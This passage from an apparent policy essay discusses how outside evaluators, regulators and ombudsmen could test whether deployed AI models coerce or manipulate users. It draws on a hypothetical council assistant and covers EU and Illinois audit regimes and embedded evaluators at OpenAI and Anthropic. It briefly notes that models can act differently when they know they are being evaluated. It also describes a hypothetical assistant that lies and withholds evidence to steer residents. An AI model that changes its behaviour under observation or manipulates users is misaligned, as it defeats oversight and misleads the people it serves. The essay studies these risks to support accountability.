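Another test is to let randomly chosen people refuse without penalty. The council draws 2,000 claimants by lot and promises in writing that they may drive for three months without losing anything. Someone outside the council keeps the list of names. Suppose 60 per cent of claimants leave the car at home under the threat, but only 9 per cent of the exempt group do. The threat then accounts for 51 of the 60 percentage points, whether or not anyone has ever been penalised. The trial will tend to understate the threat's effect, because it depends on people believing the promise, and those who most fear the council are the least likely to believe it.

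Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work with OpenAI, that models can behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Observers should therefore compare test results with logs of ordinary use, though logs can't show how a model would handle a request that nobody has made.

### Who could run the tests?

Anyone with an ordinary account can ask an assistant for the other side of an argument, and volunteers can find out what users lose by leaving. The other four tests mostly require things only the operator can provide, such as payment records, logs, complaint files or permission to experiment. Three recent arrangements give outsiders some access to AI companies.

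The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot in that category and gives OpenAI's count of about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include data access and a yearly outside audit. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function.

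Researchers can use this access only to study systemic risks and what companies do about them, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, the Croatian regulator. Those risks include harm to elections and fundamental rights, so a study of whether a chatbot wears voters down would probably qualify, but a study of how hard it is to switch chatbots might not. The Act gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments on a company's users, so for the disclosure test they would have to hope that the company had already run a suitable one.

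Researchers have been able to request data under this right since October 2025. By 20 May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests, but none had obtained any data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving.

Illinois has gone further than other American states in requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models use the most computing power. Freeman Mathis &amp; Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit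 as a check on whether a developer follows its own safety framework. That framework must mainly address catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*.

An Illinois auditor would therefore have no reason to run any of the six tests. A developer could pass the audit even if its model got a million people to take trams by making them fear losing child benefit, because that loss isn't a catastrophe in the relevant sense. The audits could support the tests only if a developer promised in its framework not to manipulate or coerce users, or if the legislature extended the Act. Still, the law requires regular outside audits, as does the Digital Services Act, which requires one every year. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have no guarantee of regular access.

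### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access to its systems like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

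Two CNA reports differ in how they describe METR's access to customer data. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data among the things that remain off limits. *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions it only as something Anthropic can redact from publications. If the evaluators can't see customer data at all, they can study what a model is inclined to do but not what has happened to people who refused or complained.

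OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December, is the work closest to the six tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says it will examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception and manipulation, among other things. Its staff will see raw records of some models' reasoning and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. They could use these to check whether a model grows more insistent after each refusal or withholds counter-evidence.

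OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it takes no payment, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That reporting term is worth copying in any contract for testing an assistant, because readers can see from the refusals where evidence is missing.

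Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), another critic, Sydney Von Arx, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

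Evaluators may also have a stake in the company's success. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

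The table gives a rough judgement of what researchers under the Digital Services Act and embedded evaluators could each contribute if the arrangements worked as intended.

| Test | Researchers under the Digital Services Act | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Partly, for penalties on the platform itself | No |
| Exit | Partly, from records of who leaves | No |
| Disclosure | Only from experiments the company has run | Partly, by checking models for covert manipulation |
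| Escalation | Yes, from logs | Partly, from test conversations |
| Objection | Partly, from complaint records | No |
| Counter-evidence | Yes, though ordinary accounts are enough | Yes |

The refusal and objection tests do worst in both columns because they depend on what an institution does with an AI system. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic decides, for example, who gets child benefit. The city's assistant also has far too few users for the Digital Services Act's rules on researcher access to apply. The council would have to write the tests into its contract for the assistant and assign them to someone it can't dismiss for an unwelcome result, such as an ombudsman, with outside researchers running the experiments.

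The observer would need more than access to the system. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of 30 experts, that effective oversight requires enough power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for putting things right. An ombudsman who discovers rising penalties but can only write to the council about them has the access but lacks the other three.

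The tests also create a danger, because comparing refusers with everyone else means linking records of where people travel, what benefits they claim and what they complain about. A council that wanted to punish its critics would need much the same file. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs that make a system accountable can also become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered records, limits on who can see what, and rules for deleting routine data. In the city's case, an outside body could hold the linked file and give the council only totals. Residents would then have to trust that body, but unlike the council, it wouldn't pay their benefits.

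### What the developers' own rules cover

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users, and observers can use these as a standard. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude models to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This is close to the disclosure test, but the model applies it to itself. It is also stricter in one way, because influence can keep working after it is disclosed even if the people affected resent it.

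The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as ways of steering. The counter-evidence test checks for these. A council's wish to fill its trams is arguably not the model's own agenda, so the rule may not cover steering on the council's behalf. OpenAI partly closes this gap with a separate commitment not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

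Both companies want their models to present the main positions on contested issues fairly by default. Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked and generally to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that even a slight push toward its own views could have a large effect on society. The concern is the pattern across all conversations, which nobody could detect by checking them one at a time.

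Under the constitution, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on the model. It must also tell users what it can't help with, even when the business deploying it set the restriction and doesn't want to explain it, so that they can look elsewhere. An assistant built on Claude should tell a resident that it can't book her car rather than silently leave car slots off the list. This makes her more likely to think of exit, but doesn't make exit any less burdensome.

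The coaching assistant would clearly break both companies' rules, since it lies about tram seats and withholds evidence. The penalty assistant probably wouldn't break their rules on manipulation, because it tells residents the truth, supplies nearly all the arguments against the cap, and explains exactly how much money they will lose. A conscientious model might still object to taking part in a scheme it judged seriously unjust, but neither document sets a baseline for refusers, limits how fast a council may raise penalties, or gives residents a way to appeal.
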